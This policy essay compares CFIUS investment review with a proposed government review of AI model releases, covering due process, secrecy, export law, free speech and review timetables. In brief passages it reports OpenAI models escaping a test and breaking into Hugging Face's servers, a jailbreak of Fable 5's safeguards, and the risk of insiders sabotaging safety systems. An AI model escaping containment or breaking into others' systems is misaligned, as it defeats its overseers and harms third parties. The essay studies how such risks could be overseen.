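The government could also pressure the developer. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to them. A listing might influence a company's next model, but its published model would remain in circulation.

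Late review would therefore be most useful as a warning. If testers found that a published model could exploit a common type of industrial controller, for example, officials could tell power companies which flaws to fix first. The companies would need to act quickly because attackers would already have the model.

For the same reason, the threat of a later review would give developers of open-weight models little incentive to file. A company with a popular hosted model would lose revenue if officials withdrew it, but an open-weight developer would risk little more than a fine, which a foreign developer might not pay. Mandatory filing therefore matters most for open-weight models.

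### A safe harbor for AI models

CFIUS can offer a nearly permanent safe harbor because it clears a particular deal, although the risk from that deal can change. If ByteDance had filed in 2017, officials might well have cleared its purchase of a video app that had not yet merged with TikTok. The safe harbor would then normally have prevented the 2019 review, even though the business had become far more important.

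AI models would raise this problem much more often. Users keep finding new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software, so they may discover abilities that testers missed. Just Security makes a related point about export controls. Congress and agencies designed them for single transfers of fixed information to known recipients, but a hosted model can produce new information for anyone who asks.

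A permanent safe harbor would be dangerous for hosted models, because officials could not act on a serious discovery made a month after release. But without one, developers would have less reason to cooperate.

A reasonable compromise would let officials reopen a case only if new tests showed a dangerous ability that the first review had missed. Officials should also have to show that the model added to the existing danger, because restricting it would achieve little if older public models could perform the same attack. CFIUS's exceptions would also carry over, so a developer that had hidden bad test results or broken its mitigation agreement would lose its protection against a reopened case.

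If officials reopened a case, the developer would have to fix the problem, but the safe harbor could still protect it from penalties for the original release because government testers had missed the problem too. Any emergency limit could expire after two weeks unless officials published a finding with the dangerous details removed.

The public would lose less by granting a broad safe harbor from penalties to an open-weight model, because officials could not recall the weights by reopening the case. But the safe harbor should cover only the version that officials tested. If another company retrained a cleared model to attack computer networks and published the result, that company should have to file for its own version.

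## Classified reasons and what the courts require

If officials refused to clear a model, the developer would want to know why. CFIUS often can't fully explain its refusals because some of its evidence comes from intelligence sources. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled on what CFIUS must still tell companies.

### What companies, the public and Congress learn

Section 721 keeps companies' filings confidential and exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. Officials can share a filing with Congress or use it in court, but they can't publish it. This benefits companies such as Norrvik, whose notice would describe its owners, its plans for Harlow Gauge and Harlow's work for the shipyard.

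CFIUS also doesn't publish its analysis of a deal or announce mitigation agreements, as Brower and Weigel (2025) point out in *Are CFIUS Decisions Legally Vulnerable?* Outsiders usually learn of a case only if the companies announce it or the President issues an order. Some companies have agreed to sell assets to avoid the publicity of an order.

The orders give few reasons. When President Barack Obama ordered the Ralls Corporation to sell four wind farm projects in 2012, he cited "credible evidence" that the company might threaten national security. He took the phrase from the statute and did not describe the evidence.

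Congress learns more than the public, but only after CFIUS finishes a case and reports to it. The annual report to Congress also has a classified version. The law once required the President to immediately send Congress a written report on each decision, partly so that the public could understand the policy behind it. By 2014 the annual report had replaced this requirement.

### Ralls and the wind farms

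Ralls was an American company with two Chinese owners, both senior managers in the Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer. In March 2012 it bought four companies that held the rights to build wind farms in Oregon, where it planned to use Sany turbines. The Navy maintained restricted airspace and a bombing zone in the area. Three of the sites were within seven miles of the restricted airspace, and the fourth was inside it even after Ralls moved that project at the Navy's urging.

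Ralls filed with CFIUS only after the purchase, when it learned that the Defense Department would file if it didn't. It lost control of the projects within three months:

| Date in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Ralls filed a 25-page notice |
| 25 July | CFIUS ordered it to stop building, clear the sites and stay away |
| 2 August | CFIUS also restricted any sale of the projects |
| 13 September | CFIUS sent the case to the President |
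| 28 September | The President ordered Ralls to sell within 90 days |

Ralls answered questions and gave officials a presentation. The company said nobody told it the main concern, and the government did not dispute that Ralls never saw the evidence.

Ralls sued, but under Section 721 the President's actions to block a deal, and the findings behind them, "shall not be subject to judicial review". A district court dismissed the case, reasoning that Ralls had bought the projects knowing the President might veto the purchase and had passed up the chance to ask for approval first.

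In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that courts could not review whether Ralls threatened national security, but could review whether the procedure behind the President's decision was constitutional. Congress had not clearly barred such claims, and courts routinely decide what a fair procedure requires.

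The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, so the court also had to decide whether Ralls had any property at stake. The court found that it did, because its rights to the projects became complete under state law when the purchase closed. According to the record, they were worth $6 million. Ralls had not given up those rights by filing after the purchase, since the rules allow companies to file before or after a deal.

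The court held that Ralls should have received notice of the intended action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to answer before the President prohibited the deal. Meetings with officials were not enough, because Ralls could not respond to concerns it didn't know about. The government could still withhold classified evidence. The judges held that Ralls was entitled to a fairer procedure even though they did not know whether it would have changed the outcome. They relied on earlier cases that established the same right to see unclassified evidence for groups the State Department had designated as terrorist organisations.

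### What changed after the ruling

The appeals court told the lower court to make sure Ralls got the evidence and a chance to reply, but it did not give Ralls its wind farms back. The government then settled, and Ralls was free to sell the projects to a buyer of its choice.

Before CFIUS acts against a deal, it now sends the companies a "Ralls letter" that summarises the risk and includes the unclassified evidence. Brower and Weigel report that CFIUS sends these letters even to investors who have not closed their deals, although the court left it unclear whether such investors have the same rights. But CFIUS withholds its analysis of why a deal falls within its jurisdiction, even though that analysis is also unclassified, which makes its jurisdiction harder to challenge.

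The letters typically arrive at least a few days before CFIUS acts, and the court set no minimum notice period. If Norrvik got its letter on day 85 of a 90-day case, it could correct a simple mistake about its shareholders but would struggle to commission an independent study of Harlow's sensor.

Companies have other arguments that courts have hardly tested. They could argue that a deal was outside CFIUS's jurisdiction or that a forced sale took their property without compensation. They could also challenge fines and other final orders that CFIUS itself issues. The D.C. Circuit has exclusive jurisdiction over these cases, and its judges can read classified evidence in private.

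Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel could have tested the limits of Ralls when they sued over President Biden's prohibition in January 2025. Biden had publicly opposed the deal long before CFIUS finished its review, so the case raised the question of whether a chance to respond means much once the President has announced his view. President Trump allowed the purchase that June, before a court had ruled on that question.

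Litigation is also slow. The Ralls opinion came more than 21 months after the President's order. A wind farm site is still useful after that long, but an AI model would probably be obsolete.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Suppose an informant tells an intelligence agency that one of Norrvik's shareholders takes instructions from a hostile government. If CFIUS showed Norrvik the report, the shareholder might work out who the informant was. Even a summary could reveal the informant if only three people knew about the arrangement. The agency might then stop sharing such reports with CFIUS, which would make later reviews less informed.

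But the informant might have confused the shareholder with someone of the same name. Norrvik could clear this up in an afternoon if it knew about the allegation. Otherwise, it could lose the purchase because of the mistake.

In the Ralls case, government lawyers conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace. Officials may have had a good secret reason to treat Ralls differently, or they may have treated it unfairly, and outsiders have little way to tell which.

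The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some support to both sides. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" by calling the company a supply-chain risk (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found no credible threat behind the decision and concluded that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). But a divided D.C. Circuit panel found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

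These rulings concern Pentagon purchases, and a government usually has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to stop a company from selling to everyone else. Still, judges disagreed so much about a national security claim that it seems unwise to leave such claims entirely to the officials who make them. Letting a judge read the secret evidence is a reasonable compromise because it protects the informant and gives someone outside the agency a chance to spot a weak case.

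### The unpublished framework

The White House decided not to publish its AI framework, so Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies on 1 September 2026 for the text, the terms of participation, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority behind the framework. The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks.

Its complaint argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of the programme can't know why. Secrecy may also hide gaps in the tests. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts in August, but the evaluators can't tell whether the government's review tests for such behaviour, so they can't warn officials if it doesn't.

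Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another. The group has no proof that this has happened under the framework and is unlikely to get any without the records.

Secrecy also helps large developers, whether or not anyone intends it to, because the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

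The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that some tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. As Tillipman argues, this reasoning justifies keeping the tests secret, but not the standard behind them.

On 30 October, the government refused to release the records, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include the seven-page framework, which the government withheld partly under the exemption for classified information. In August, however, a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that officials don't have to broadcast things just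 because they are unclassified. Perhaps only part of the framework is classified, in which case officials should be able to release the rest.

Secrecy is easier to defend when it protects the developers' own information. According to Axios, the draft that companies saw in August would limit which employees could access a model during the 30-day review and require secure storage and detailed logs.

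Protections like these could also make a mandatory review easier to defend in court. The AI developer xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The company calls the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that the law forces it to speak against its will, as William Simpson explains. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that trade secrets can be constitutionally protected property if their owner reasonably expected them to stay confidential. A confidential filing like Norrvik's would be less open to these objections because competitors would never see it.

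### Testing the letter to Anthropic against Ralls

The 12 June letter to Anthropic would probably have failed the standard in Ralls, if that standard applied. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. It received no detailed explanation and had no chance to answer the evidence.

The standard may not have applied to the controls on Anthropic's models. Ralls was about a permanent order to sell a business, whereas the controls lasted 18 days. Courts also let officials act first in a real emergency if they hold a hearing soon afterwards. But Anthropic had already released the models to paying customers, and the Ralls opinion recognises valid contracts as property.

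A hearing could have made a difference. If officials had shown Anthropic the Amazon report before Anthropic's customers lost access, the company could have argued that older models could do the same things.

An AI agency could often disclose more than CFIUS does, because much of its evidence would come from testing the developer's own product. It would also need to describe any jailbreak it found so that the developer could fix it. The results of weapons tests are harder to disclose, because telling a developer that its model had answered correctly could confirm a secret. In those cases, officials could tell the developer the general subject and how serious the problem is, then show the details to a few employees with security clearances. A small start-up might have no cleared employees, so the agency would need to help some of its staff get clearances in advance.

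### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the June letter in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the ban on foreign nationals covered part of its team.

Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to set the letter aside. It also planned to seek an order suspending the letter in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company can't regain the ground it loses to competitors during a shutdown. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion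 also argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under export-control law.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, leaving no order for the court to set aside. It is unclear whether Legion has continued the suit. If it has, the government can argue that the case is moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in August 2026, when it ruled that a challenge to a freeze on federal grants became moot once the government withdrew the memorandum behind it (Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*).

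Legion's best reply would come from the *Ralls* opinion. CFIUS's August 2012 order lasted 57 days before the President replaced it, but the court still let Ralls challenge it. The court did so because such orders always end before the courts can finish reviewing them, and because Ralls planned to buy more wind farms and could easily face another order.

An 18-day control is even harder to litigate before it ends, so Legion would satisfy the first part of that test. It would also have to show that it could reasonably expect the same treatment again. The government could answer that the letter was a response to one jailbreak of one model. If a court agreed, officials could restrict models for a few weeks at a time and lift the restrictions before any judge ruled on whether they had the power to impose them.

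### Statutory authority

Congress expressly gave the President power to block foreign takeovers. The June letter relied on general export-control law, which nobody had used in this way before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several weaknesses in that approach. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it barred all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Access by a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology, and a Fable user receives answers without ever seeing the weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

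Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Treating a chatbot's answers more strictly would be odd.

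Commerce's argument would be stronger for open-weight models, because giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as releasing technology. But the rules exempt widely disseminated software, and that exemption may cover published weights, so Commerce would have a better case if it acted before publication.

Export-control law shields Commerce from ordinary lawsuits over how agencies make decisions. But Brower and Weigel point out that the D.C. Circuit once allowed a claim that the Commerce Secretary had exceeded the powers granted by an earlier export law. A developer could make a similar claim, and since 2024 judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable.

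### Freedom of speech

Even if Congress expressly authorised release review, developers could object under the First Amendment. CFIUS mostly decides who may own a business, which seldom restricts what anyone can say. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it accepted that Congress was targeting foreign control of the app and its users' data, not the videos. Officials reviewing an AI model would find it harder to argue that they were not targeting content, since they might block the model because of what it could tell people.

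An order to hold back a model could also count as a prior restraint, which stops a publication before it appears. Courts rarely allow prior restraints. This argument against an order is probably strongest for open-weight models, because publishing weights resembles publishing source code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. An appeals court panel sided with him in 1999, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

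The government could reasonably answer that nobody reads a model's weights to learn its developer's opinions, and that a model that breaks into computer networks is more like a tool than a book. Courts might also accept a narrow restriction on detailed instructions for building weapons. A general power to delay any capable model would be harder to justify, because most of what such a model writes is harmless.

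If courts treated a release as speech, they would probably examine the timetable closely. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for censoring films. The Court said censors must decide within a short fixed period, prove that a film is unprotected and get a prompt ruling from a court. A 90-day review followed by a presidential decision that no court could reconsider would fit these requirements badly. Congress would be safer with a shorter review and a right to a hearing within days, before a judge who could read the classified test results.

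## A model release on the CFIUS timetable

How short an AI review needs to be depends partly on what a developer loses while it waits. To put numbers on that loss, suppose a fictional developer, Fennimore, has built Quill, a hosted model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fennimore has to follow the full CFIUS procedure and can't release Quill until it has an answer.

### Quill's case, day by day

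Fennimore sends officials a draft filing on day 0. If they work as fast as CFIUS did in 2025, they comment on day 7. They ask for a copy of Quill without its safeguards, which Fennimore supplies with its formal notice on day 14. The 45-day review begins when officials accept the notice on day 19.

The testers find little at first. On day 50 they give Quill better software tools, and it breaks into a type of controller that power stations use. Without this discovery, Fennimore would probably receive clearance on day 64 (19 + 45). Instead, the Energy Department objects and officials open an investigation.

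They spend the next month repeating the attack and checking whether older models can do it too. On day 95 they propose that Fennimore block certain requests and admit only approved customers for the first six weeks. The investigation ends on day 109 (19 + 90) with the two sides still arguing, so the agencies refer the case to the President, who must announce a decision by day 124.

Alternatively, Fennimore could withdraw its notice on day 109 and refile it the same day. If officials took another five days to accept it, the second round would start on day 114:

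| Milestone | One filing | One refiling |
|---|---|---|
| Officials accept the notice | Day 19 | Day 19 |
| First review ends | Day 64 | Day 64 |
| First investigation ends | Day 109 | Day 109 |
| Officials accept the refiled notice | – | Day 114 |
| Second review ends | – | Day 159 |
| Second investigation ends | – | Day 204 |
| The President decides | Day 124 | Day 219 |

If officials matched the 2025 pace of CFIUS, they would take about 7 days to accept a declaration, the short form of filing, and 30 days to assess it. The developer of a model that raised no concerns could then get an answer on day 37. For a model like Quill, officials would probably ask for a full notice instead.

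### How often developers release models

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The table shows its next four releases, and four from Anthropic that were open to the public:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the developer's previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | – |
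| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 12 |

These seven gaps average 46 days, one day longer than a CFIUS review. At that pace, Fennimore would have Quill's successor ready before officials finished reviewing Quill.

The average includes both major new models and modest updates, and not every update would need a review. David Sacks has described the June order as covering only a real jump in cyber ability, not an update like the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. If one release in three needed a full filing, filings would come about 138 days apart, and most cases would finish before the next one began.

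Releases are much closer together across the whole industry. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) found that flagship releases from seven developers came 38 days apart on average in 2023 and 14 days apart in 2025. The first half of 2026 had 23, or about one every eight days. Releases also bunch together. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 all appeared between 16 and 24 April, according to monkfrom.earth's *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days* (2026).

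A leading model therefore doesn't lead for long. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, puts the average time at the top at 41 days. This is one investor's count, and another ranking might give a different figure. On that estimate, a 45-day review could outlast the whole period in which Quill would have been the best model available, but only if Fennimore's rivals didn't have to wait as well. A rule that delayed every American developer equally would change their order much less.

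Tunguz also estimates that models keep from under 10% to about 40% of their new customers for five months. At those rates, customers who got tired of waiting for Fennimore to release Quill would soon find another model, but many of them would probably try Quill when it came out.

### Delay as a share of a model's lead

Foreign developers of open-weight models are the rivals least likely to wait. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. The gap has averaged 8 points on that index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

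Four months is about 122 days. If Quill started with an average lead and sat finished while officials examined it, a day-64 clearance would use up about half of the lead:

| Delay | Days | Release gaps of 46 days | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in limited preview | 13 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Fable 5 unavailable | 18 | 0.4 | 15% |
| Maximum under the June order | 30 | 0.7 | 25% |
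| Quill cleared on a short filing | 37 | 0.8 | 30% |
| Quill cleared in review | 64 | 1.4 | 52% |
| Maximum under the abandoned draft order | 90 | 2.0 | 74% |
| Quill cleared after an investigation | 109 | 2.4 | 89% |
| President decides on Quill | 124 | 2.7 | 102% |
| President decides after one refiling | 219 | 4.8 | 180% |

The delays differ in kind. About 20 companies were using GPT-5.6 during its 13-day delay, whereas Fable 5's customers lost a model they had already built into their work. The order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer.

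The four-month figure may also overstate how fast a lead disappears. Epoch AI reports in a separate analysis that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the same index since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point lead would last almost seven months, and waiting for a presidential decision on day 124 would use up about 60% of it instead of all of it. Both figures can be right if the closed models improved unusually fast in 2026, at about 24 points a year. In that case the four-month figure is the better guide for now, but it could change within a few releases.

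A delayed release might also slow the followers down, because some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones and can't query Quill until Fennimore releases it. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the four months depends on this practice, so the percentages in the table are probably best read as upper limits.

### What could run beside the developer's own testing

The table treats Quill as finished and idle, but developers already spend weeks testing a model before they release it. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and hardening it against attacks. If Fennimore tested Quill for six weeks and sent its draft filing on the first day of testing, a clearance on day 64 would delay the launch by 22 days instead of 64.

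Much of the government's work could fit into those six weeks. Officials could run dangerous-capability tests on a nearly final version without waiting for Fennimore to finish its safeguards. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards for national security tests, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers government. Officials would have to test the safeguards later, once Fennimore had built them.

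The last steps are hard to overlap. Officials have to confirm that the final model behaves like the one they tested, and they can't negotiate conditions for a danger they haven't found yet. A bad result on day 50, as in Quill's case, would extend the wait no matter how early testing had started.

Outside auditors could do some of the work. AI developers have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). If the auditors reported their tests in a standard form, officials could repeat a sample instead of starting from scratch. Third Way warns that private verifiers paid by the developers could approve models without proper scrutiny and would have more trouble getting classified information. Officials should therefore run the weapons tests themselves, and should not tell the developer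 in advance which of an auditor's results they will check.

### What testers can find in 72 hours, 30 days or 90 days

Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for acute threats, which is long enough to check a specific claim. Rasser calls it "claim triage" because testers would compare one reported exploit with results they already had from the model's earlier review. For example, if a customer reported that Quill had written working attack code, testers could repeat the prompts, try them on older models and judge whether Quill made the attack any easier. Such a review would have been useful in June, when the government restricted Fable 5 after what Rasser describes as a 24-hour scramble.

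The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, also uses 72 hours, but as a reporting deadline. A licensed private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have that long to tell the Commerce Secretary. The deadline wouldn't require anyone to test a new model in three days.

Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests carefully. The computing may take only a small part of that time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains that a model's score depends increasingly on the software tools around it, so testers have to try different set-ups to find the most it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A team that skipped this work could have cleared Quill because its first attempts were unimpressive.

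In ninety days, testers could also build a new test for an ability they hadn't expected, or repeat the main tests after the developer retrained the model. But IFP describes testing for hidden backdoors and for resistance to deliberate attack as an open research problem, so more time wouldn't settle either question for any particular model.

Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite all the earlier testing, which shows that testing time alone can give little reassurance. A longer review might have caught the problem, but customers will always try more things than testers can.

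The GPT-5.6 preview is weak evidence of how long testing takes. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and discussions with OpenAI's executives, so some of the 13 days may have been taken up by the discussions.

### Who would do the testing

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, while CFIUS receives about 40 filings every six weeks. A CFIUS filing is mostly documents, and nine agencies share the analysis, but evaluating a model requires hands-on testing, large amounts of computing power and staff who could earn far more in industry.

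Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. IFP estimated CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at $15 million, with $10 million from its regular appropriation and the rest from a temporary loan. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP thinks CAISI could do basic evaluations for $26 million a year but would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. Third Way wants at least $100 million.

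The organisation was also struggling by the autumn. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its annual budget of $10 million was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, although others think closer ties might bring in more money.

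At the early 2026 rate, the seven developers in Segreto's count would release about 46 flagship models a year. If each model went through a 45-day review, officials would be examining about six at any time (46 × 45 ÷ 365), with about five CAISI employees per model, including managers and support staff. If every review took 90 days, they would be examining about 11 at a time, with fewer than three employees per model.

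This somewhat overstates the load, because two of the seven developers are Chinese and might never file, and other agencies would lend staff. But releases cluster, so an average of six could easily mean ten in a busy month. CFIUS can spread a surge across nine agencies with their own experts, but CAISI would probably fall behind and would most likely respond by making developers wait for the review period to start.

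Funding would help most before the review begins. IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into building tests, which it thinks could last many years without major updates. That seems optimistic for cyber tests, given how fast models improve, but it still makes sense to build the tests early. An agency that has its tests and a secure computer ready can begin testing on the first day. If it has to build the tests during the review, it will use up the 45 days and ask for more time.

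### The case that the clock is too slow

Under a timetable designed for company takeovers, models could be obsolete by the time they are cleared. Quill's successor would be ready around day 46, and by day 124 Fennimore would have two or three newer models waiting. Third Way, which supports mandatory review, acknowledges that frontier models ship on a timescale of months while government agencies can take years to act.

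The security benefit would shrink as the case went on. Suppose officials still had Quill under review on day 150, and a foreign developer published an open-weight model that could attack the same controllers. The delay would then protect nobody, because attackers could use the foreign model while American power companies were still waiting for the one that could have helped them find the flaw. Given Epoch AI's four-month figure, this is realistic for any case the developer withdraws and refiles, and possible for a case that goes to the President.

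This is a strong argument against routinely requiring the second round and the full 90 days, but a weaker one against the 45-day review. A model cleared on day 64 would still have about half its lead, and more if Fennimore's own testing ran during the review. If Quill could break into power stations, two months for operators to repair their controllers would be worth much more than Fennimore's lost sales.

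### The case for a known delay

Rasser makes the best case for accepting a scheduled wait. He proposes a 30-day wait before release, largely overlapping with the developer's own testing, and calls this a known cost that companies can price. The cost of a sudden shutdown has no clear upper limit, because nobody knows when it will come or how long it will last. He also expects an official clearance to help American developers sell their models abroad, much as FedRAMP approval helped cloud companies sell to federal agencies.

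A delay before launch affects customers very differently from a shutdown after it. Suppose a hospital plans to use Quill to check its billing. If the launch is a month late, the hospital keeps using its old model for another month. But if officials shut Quill down after the hospital has rebuilt its billing around the model, its billing stops. Legion LegalTech told a court in June that this kind of loss threatened its survival.

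Still, a scheduled delay would affect every developer, and shutdowns are rare. Segreto counted 23 flagship releases in the first half of 2026, and the government forced one withdrawal, which lasted 18 days. If a CFIUS-style review had delayed each release by 22 days, as in the example with six weeks of parallel testing, the total delay would have been 506 days. Avoided shutdowns alone would justify that review only if one day of shutdown did as much harm as 28 days of delay. That is possible for a product with millions of users, but it's a demanding standard. A 30-day review that fitted inside the developer's six weeks of testing would add almost no delay, so even one avoided shutdown would justify it.

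The calculation also assumes that a review prevents shutdowns, but Fable 5 had been through government testing before its launch. Rasser proposes limiting the emergency power itself. Officials could still restrict a model after a 72-hour review, but they would need an independently validated finding and a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Without such limits, Fennimore could wait 64 days for clearance and still lose Quill the following week.

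## How a model release differs from a foreign investment

Congress could choose any deadline it liked for reviewing Fennimore's model, Quill, and the officials would still be doing a different job from CFIUS.

### Who controls it and what it can do

CFIUS examines who will control an asset. According to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the process is meant to keep sensitive American technology, data and real estate "away from malign foreign actors" while staying open to desirable investment. If Norrvik bought Harlow, the risk would come from Norrvik's new power to decide where Harlow's pressure sensors and their designs go, because the sensors themselves would be no more dangerous than before.

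In a release review, officials assess what a product can do in anyone's hands. If Quill can break into power station controllers, it is dangerous because any customer might use it that way, and officials can't investigate every customer. The threat part of the CFIUS analysis, which concerns a particular buyer, is therefore much less useful, and officials mostly have to assume that someone hostile will try to misuse the product.

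Refusing a model release also has different consequences from refusing an investment. If the President prohibited Norrvik's purchase, Harlow would go on making gauges and could look for another buyer. If officials blocked Quill, power companies couldn't use it to find flaws in their own systems. CFIUS can reasonably consider only national security, but an AI agency that did the same would ignore much of the harm a refusal can do. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a broader test, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a harder judgement than CFIUS has to make, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

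Blocking a model release also removes less of the danger than blocking a foreign investment. A prohibited buyer never gets control of the business, but a blocked model stays on the developer's computers, where staff may use it and spies may try to steal it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, not while serving customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore seems right that rules about models should be part of a regime covering all of the developer's activities, including how it handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. A review that starts only when a developer plans a release, as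 a CFIUS review starts with a planned deal, would come too late for these risks.

### A signed contract and a changing model

A contract fixes the terms of Norrvik's purchase. Harlow's business may change in later years, but the sale that CFIUS cleared will not.

Quill would never be finished in this sense. Fennimore would keep updating it. Even if Fennimore changed nothing, a customer with better tools could discover something a week after clearance that the testers had missed.

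Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that "point-in-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements". Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All three authors would rather certify how a developer works and monitors its models than certify one model on one day. CFIUS does something similar when it monitors mitigation agreements. Most deals it clears have no such agreement, whereas continuous monitoring would have to be the norm for AI models.

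Certifying a developer's procedures would not be enough, because a careful company can still build a dangerous model. Officials would also need to test the important models.

The July FRONTIER Act is meant to combine the two. A private verifier would assess each of the largest developers continuously and report at least every six months. At the release pace of early 2026, one report could cover four models from the same company.

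The bill would also require a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if that change makes a new risk assessment necessary. Examples include adding a feature, letting customers retrain the model and publishing its weights. Including publication is sensible, because a hosted model loses most of its controls when its weights are published. But the definition appears to cover only changes in deployment, so it would not require a new report from Fennimore if an outside programmer built a tool that made Quill much better at hacking.

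### Foreign buyers and American developers

CFIUS can review a deal only if a foreign party is involved, whereas a release review would mostly bind American companies. A president loses little domestic support by blocking a Chinese fund from buying a chip company. But the government wants American AI developers to succeed, buys their products and sometimes quarrels with them in public. It might therefore be too lenient with a company it favours or too harsh with one that criticises it.

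Writing for the Center for American Progress, Conner gives a hypothetical example in which an administration could use the present secret arrangements to name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner, with early access to the latest models before an election, and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Politics might also hurt Norrvik, as it hurt Nippon Steel, but a CFIUS decision on Norrvik's purchase would not give officials control over a tool that political parties, newspapers and government critics all use.

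CFIUS can also use nationality to simplify its work, for example by exempting some Canadian and British investors. A release review could not exempt Quill just because its developer, Fennimore, is American. Every CFIUS case also involves a business or property in the United States, which gives American courts something to act on, but a Chinese developer can publish weights without owning anything in the country.

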